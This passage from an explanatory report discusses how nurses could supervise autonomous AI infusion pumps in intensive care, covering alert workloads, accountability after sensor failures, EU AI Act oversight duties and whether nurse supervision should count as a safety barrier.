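| Attention per pump, if one person divides an hour equally | Varies with the patient's other care | 3 minutes 45 seconds | 22 seconds |

Nobody can judge a patient's insulin dose in 22 seconds, so remote staff would mostly wait for alerts. In the earlier example, the early alert went off 108 times in 1,000 pump-shifts, and 9 of those alerts were real. At that rate, 160 pumps would produce about 17 alerts a shift. If each took ten minutes to sort out, one person could handle them in just under three hours. But if a faulty update set off all 160 pumps at once, that person would need almost 27 hours.

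Bedside nurses would also have more to attend to if more of a patient's pumps became autonomous. A member of the education staff told Sujan and colleagues that steroids, adrenaline and changes in feeding all affect blood sugar, and that staff mix some drugs in a sugar solution. If one autonomous pump raised the adrenaline dose, the insulin pump might respond to the resulting change in blood sugar. Two pumps form one pair that could interact in this way, 6 pumps form 15 pairs and 12 pumps form 66. The nurse would have to know which pairs mattered, though most would not.

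On this reasoning, the bedside nurse should keep the power to act, and a specialist should look for patterns across the unit. A remote centre would be most useful as a second opinion at night. Nobody has tested any of the three arrangements with autonomous pumps.

### Nurses who already supervise AI

No published account seems to describe a hospital employing an AI nurse specialist to look after autonomous pumps, which is unsurprising because no intensive care unit routinely uses such pumps for insulin. The nearest examples are nurses who supervise other kinds of AI.

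*Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, the November 2026 review, examined 28 reports. To meet all its criteria, a system had to:

- take more than one action towards a goal;
- change what it did next because of information it obtained while running;
- use an outside tool, act on its surroundings or pass the case to a person when conditions called for it.

An autonomous insulin pump would probably qualify, but none of the 28 reports was about one. Thirteen met all three criteria, 11 failed at least one, and four did not give enough information to judge. Of the 13, only two tested nurses and AI working together in live care. Four others tested robots without nurses or patients.

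The two live studies used different kinds of supervision. In one, a chatbot talked to patients at an outpatient reception, and a nurse stepped in when the software flagged an answer as uncertain. The 1,080 patients who had this service were more satisfied than the 1,084 who dealt only with nurses. But the software failed to flag six of the 40 answers that researchers later identified as uncertain or potentially harmful.

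In the other study, an automated system telephoned 1,431 patients to prepare them for medical procedures. A registered nurse reviewed and signed off on every call, and the system was not allowed to give medication advice.

A remote centre that waited for alerts, as the chatbot service did, would miss the drifting sensor in the earlier example. Reviewing every decision, as the nurses did with the telephone calls, is impractical with a pump that changes the dose every few minutes. Scheduled blood tests are a middle option because they check only a sample of the pump's decisions but do not depend on the pump to send an alert.

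### Would the pump free any time?

A hospital might hope that the pump will save enough nursing time for nurses to supervise it. Several people in the SAM interviews expected AI to free up time, but some staff who worked directly with patients doubted it. One intensive care nurse thought it "would probably only free up seconds".

The saving is somewhat larger for insulin, because hourly dose calculations take about 17 minutes of a 12-hour shift. It would be greater if the pump's sensor also replaced most of the hourly blood tests. But staff told Sujan and colleagues that existing computer systems could take several minutes to accept an entry. Two five-minute false alarms and one slow entry would use up most of the 17 minutes.

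Sujan and colleagues warn that any time saved could go into other work away from the bedside. They cite research suggesting that doctors now spend more time entering data into electronic records than with patients. Nurses using an autonomous pump could similarly have to recalibrate sensors, clear warnings and restore lost connections.

This matters to patients as well as to managers. All four former patients in the interviews valued nurses' company. One accepted that machines might do a very good job but said, "I think people still need that little human contact."

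The two live studies in the agentic AI review don't settle the question. The telephone study estimated that nurses spent 8.9 minutes preparing each patient, compared with the usual 20 minutes that nurses reported. But the researchers calculated the 8.9 minutes from when nurses signed reports, and they had no concurrent comparison group. Neither study measured nurses' total workload. A hospital should therefore time the whole job, including alarms and blood tests, before it removes any nurses from the rota.

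### What the hospital owes the supervisor

First, nurses need the authority to override the pump themselves. Clinicians in the SAM interviews thought manual overrides would help them stay in control, but an override helps little if a nurse needs a doctor's permission to use it. The intensive care nurse in Jordan who spoke of carrying risk without authority described this problem.

A hospital could write a rule allowing any nurse supervising the pump to pause insulin or end automatic control before calling the doctor. The rule should also protect nurses who had a good reason to stop a pump that turned out to be working. For noradrenaline, the doctor would need to prescribe the manual rate in advance.

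The rota should also allow time for checks. If a nurse needs five minutes to take a separate blood sample, test it and compare the result with the display, a check every four hours takes 15 minutes of a 12-hour shift. That is easy to fit in for one pump, but similar checks for a patient with 12 autonomous pumps would take three hours, or a quarter of the shift. Whoever covers the nurse's break should be competent to do the check.

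A nurse who finds a fault needs somewhere to report it. Participants in the SAM interviews said manufacturers have only sporadic contact with the people who use their devices, often after something has gone wrong. One developer wanted to hear when a system malfunctioned, but said hospitals and manufacturers would first have to agree who pays for collecting the data.

Alqaisi and colleagues recommend that nurse managers set up clear routes for raising concerns and monitor safety events that involve AI. They also want nurses involved in choosing the systems. A project listed in Nottingham University Business School's *Autonomous incidents* set out to map what organisations need in order to learn from failures of autonomous systems. It ran in 2023 and 2024, with England's care regulator as a partner.

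Nurses who report a problem must also be told what caused it. Suppose a nurse ends automatic control because the blood test shows 5 and the display shows 8. If the manufacturer later finds that the sensor had drifted, telling the nurse confirms that the decision was right. If the sensor was accurate and the blood sample was contaminated, the nurse can learn to take the next sample from a different place. A nurse who hears nothing back can't learn from the report and may not bother to report the next mismatch.

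### Who answers for a missed failure?

Several people in the SAM interviews feared that clinicians would be blamed. One hospital staff member was unsure who an AI system would be accountable to, and thought responsibility would end up with the clinician. A technology developer expected clinicians to be held responsible almost by default unless they could prove otherwise.

An intensive care nurse imagined a patient dying because the pump had stopped giving noradrenaline. The nurse did not expect a coroner to accept the lack of a warning from the pump as an excuse: "It's my pin number, it's still my patient." A PIN is a UK nurse's professional registration number.

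Professional codes support part of what this nurse said. According to the agentic AI review, the International Council of Nurses holds nurses personally accountable for ethical practice, for staying competent and for their judgement when they accept or delegate responsibility. The 2018 edition of the UK Nursing and Midwifery Council's Code requires nurses to work within the limits of their competence and to act without delay if they believe a patient is at risk. The American Nurses Association's 2022 statement on AI holds nurses accountable for their practice even when technology fails.

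These codes make nurses answerable for their own practice, not for everything the pump does. According to the review, such documents do not determine who is legally liable. It is fair to ask a nurse whether the scheduled blood test took place and what happened after the result, but the nurse did not design the sensor or decide how many staff would be on duty.

The table applies this distinction to invented cases in which a drifting sensor harms a patient. The right-hand column is a judgement about fairness rather than law, which differs between countries.

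| What the investigation finds | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| The nurse had time for the scheduled blood test but skipped it | The nurse, for the missed test |
| The nurse saw the gap but was not allowed to end automatic control | The hospital |
| The manufacturer advised a test every four hours, but the unit's rules asked for one a shift | The hospital |
| The manufacturer knew that the sensor drifted and left this out of the instructions | The manufacturer |
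| The nurse did every test on time, and the sensor failed soon after one of them | The manufacturer and hospital, who must decide whether the tests are frequent enough |

More than one party may be at fault for a missed failure. If a nurse skips a test that most nurses on the unit also skip, the hospital has to explain why this is common.

Some interviewees hoped that the pump's own records would settle such questions, because an AI system can log every reading and action without relying on anyone's memory. But if the sensor drifted, the log would show a blood sugar of 8 all night, a dose within its limits and no action by the nurse. An investigator who had only the log might conclude that the pump had worked perfectly. The investigator would also need the separate blood results and the sensor itself to find the fault, and the staffing record for that night to judge the nurse fairly.

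Participants also thought that AI experts should take part in investigations and that manufacturers should be much more closely involved than they are now. But manufacturers might delay an investigation to protect their reputation, or refuse to share commercially valuable training data. One developer said that a company would have to hand over data such as test results if a case went to court. A hospital could avoid some of the delay by requiring access to logs and test data in the purchase contract.

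Little research shows which of these arrangements would work. None of the 28 reports in the agentic AI review tested who was held accountable after an AI error, how the hospital responded or what redress the patient received.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has the most detailed legal rules on human supervision of AI. It does not apply to hospitals in England, where the SAM project took place, but a manufacturer that sold the pump in both markets would probably build one version to meet the EU rules.

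The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses of AI listed in Annex III of the Act. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, it postponed them to 2 August 2028.

The August 2028 date applies to medical devices. *Annex I* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the EU's medical device regulation in Section A of that list, and the Omnibus removed only machinery from the section. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves fall outside the high-risk category. A pump that changes insulin doses by itself would not be one of these simple devices.

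A system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. But if it is meant for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design doesn't change.

The duties themselves could also change. The Omnibus lets the European Commission limit requirements that device law already covers equally well. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would move medical devices to Section B of Annex I, where very little of the AI Act would apply to them. The law firm Taylor Wessing still described that revision as forthcoming after EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on the Omnibus in May 2026.

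As the law stands, the manufacturer's duties on supervision are in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The manufacturer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override what it does;
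- stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

The last duty is especially important for a pump. For noradrenaline, a safe state would have to include a suitable manual rate. The duty on automation bias is weaker. Article 14 applies it particularly to systems that give information or recommendations, but an autonomous pump acts without waiting for anyone to agree. The spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues also suggested that being aware of automation bias may do little to prevent it.

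The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The hospital must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. If staff have reason to think that the system may be dangerous even when they follow the instructions, the hospital must suspend its use and inform the manufacturer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, the hospital must inform the manufacturer first and immediately.

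A nurse in an EU hospital could use Article 26 as a legal argument for the authority and time described earlier. The Omnibus weakened a separate duty, which had required organisations to ensure that all staff who worked with AI had sufficient AI literacy. Organisations now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. The duty to give overseers of high-risk systems the necessary training remains.

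The Act leaves hospitals free to organise their own staff. It sets no maximum number of pumps per nurse, no minimum time for checks and no minimum share of faults that a supervisor must catch. A hospital could assign one nurse to oversee 40 pumps and claim to comply. Whether a regulator would accept that as "necessary support" is untested.

### Should supervision count as a safety barrier?

In safety engineering, a barrier is something that stops a fault from causing harm, such as a pump's dose limit. When manufacturers estimate how dangerous a pump is, they have to decide whether to count the supervising nurse as a barrier.

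There are good reasons to count the nurse's supervision as a safeguard. Nurses have information the pump lacks, such as that a patient's feed is about to stop. In the simulation by Festor and colleagues, intensive care doctors would have stopped most of the dangerous doses. The AI Act also treats human oversight as a way to reduce risks, particularly those that remain after the manufacturer has met the Act's other requirements. And if supervision weren't formally counted, a manager under pressure to save money might see no reason to pay for it.

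Critics reply that people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails. Sujan and colleagues cite a March 2018 crash in which a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The software at first failed to classify her correctly, and the safety driver, who was there to take over, was using a phone. Better software can make people even less watchful by building trust. Similarly, according to the agentic AI review, having a nurse at the end of a process does not prove that the nurse's review was informed, timely or independent enough to control the risk.

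Counting a barrier that doesn't work has a cost, as an invented example shows:

faults that get past the nurse = hidden faults × (1 − share the nurse catches)

Suppose a hospital's pumps have 20 hidden faults a year, and the manufacturer assumes that nurses will catch 90% of them. Its safety estimate is then that nurses will miss 2 faults a year. If they catch only 50%, they will miss 10, five times the estimate. The hospital may have bought a less reliable pump, or put off buying a better sensor, because the estimate overstated how many faults nurses would catch. When one of the missed faults harms a patient, the nurse is also the easiest person to blame.

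The critics are right that a safety estimate should give no credit for an experienced nurse's general watchfulness, but it can count a specific task, because a hospital can measure how reliably nurses do it. Suppose an audit finds that nurses do 90% of the four-hourly blood tests on time, and that they notice and act on 95% of the dangerous gaps those tests reveal. The tests would then catch about 86% (0.90 × 0.95) of the faults they can reveal. The manufacturer could use that figure for a drifting sensor, but not for a syringe at the wrong strength, which the blood test would miss.

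The FDA takes a similar position in its guidance by asking for test results from any manufacturer that relies on the user to step in. The credit should also lapse when the conditions in which it was measured change. If each nurse had one patient during the audit and now has two, the 86% no longer applies.
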